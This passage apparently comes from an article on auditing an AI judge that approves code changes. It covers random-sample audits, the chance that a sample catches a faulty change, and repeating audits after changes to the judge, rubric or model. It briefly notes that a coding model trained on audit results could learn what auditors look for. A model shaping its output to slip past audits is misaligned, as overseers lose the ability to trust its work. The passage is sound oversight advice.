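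That leaves auditing, in which people carefully check a random sample of what the judge approved. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms but not the mistakes the tool missed, which are in the code it didn't flag. If 2% of approved changes contain a serious fault, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty change, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

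The team should keep the audit results out of the coding model's training, or the model will also start to learn what the auditors look for. The team also has to repeat the audit whenever it changes the judge, the rubric or the coding model, because each change can introduce errors that the last sample didn't contain.
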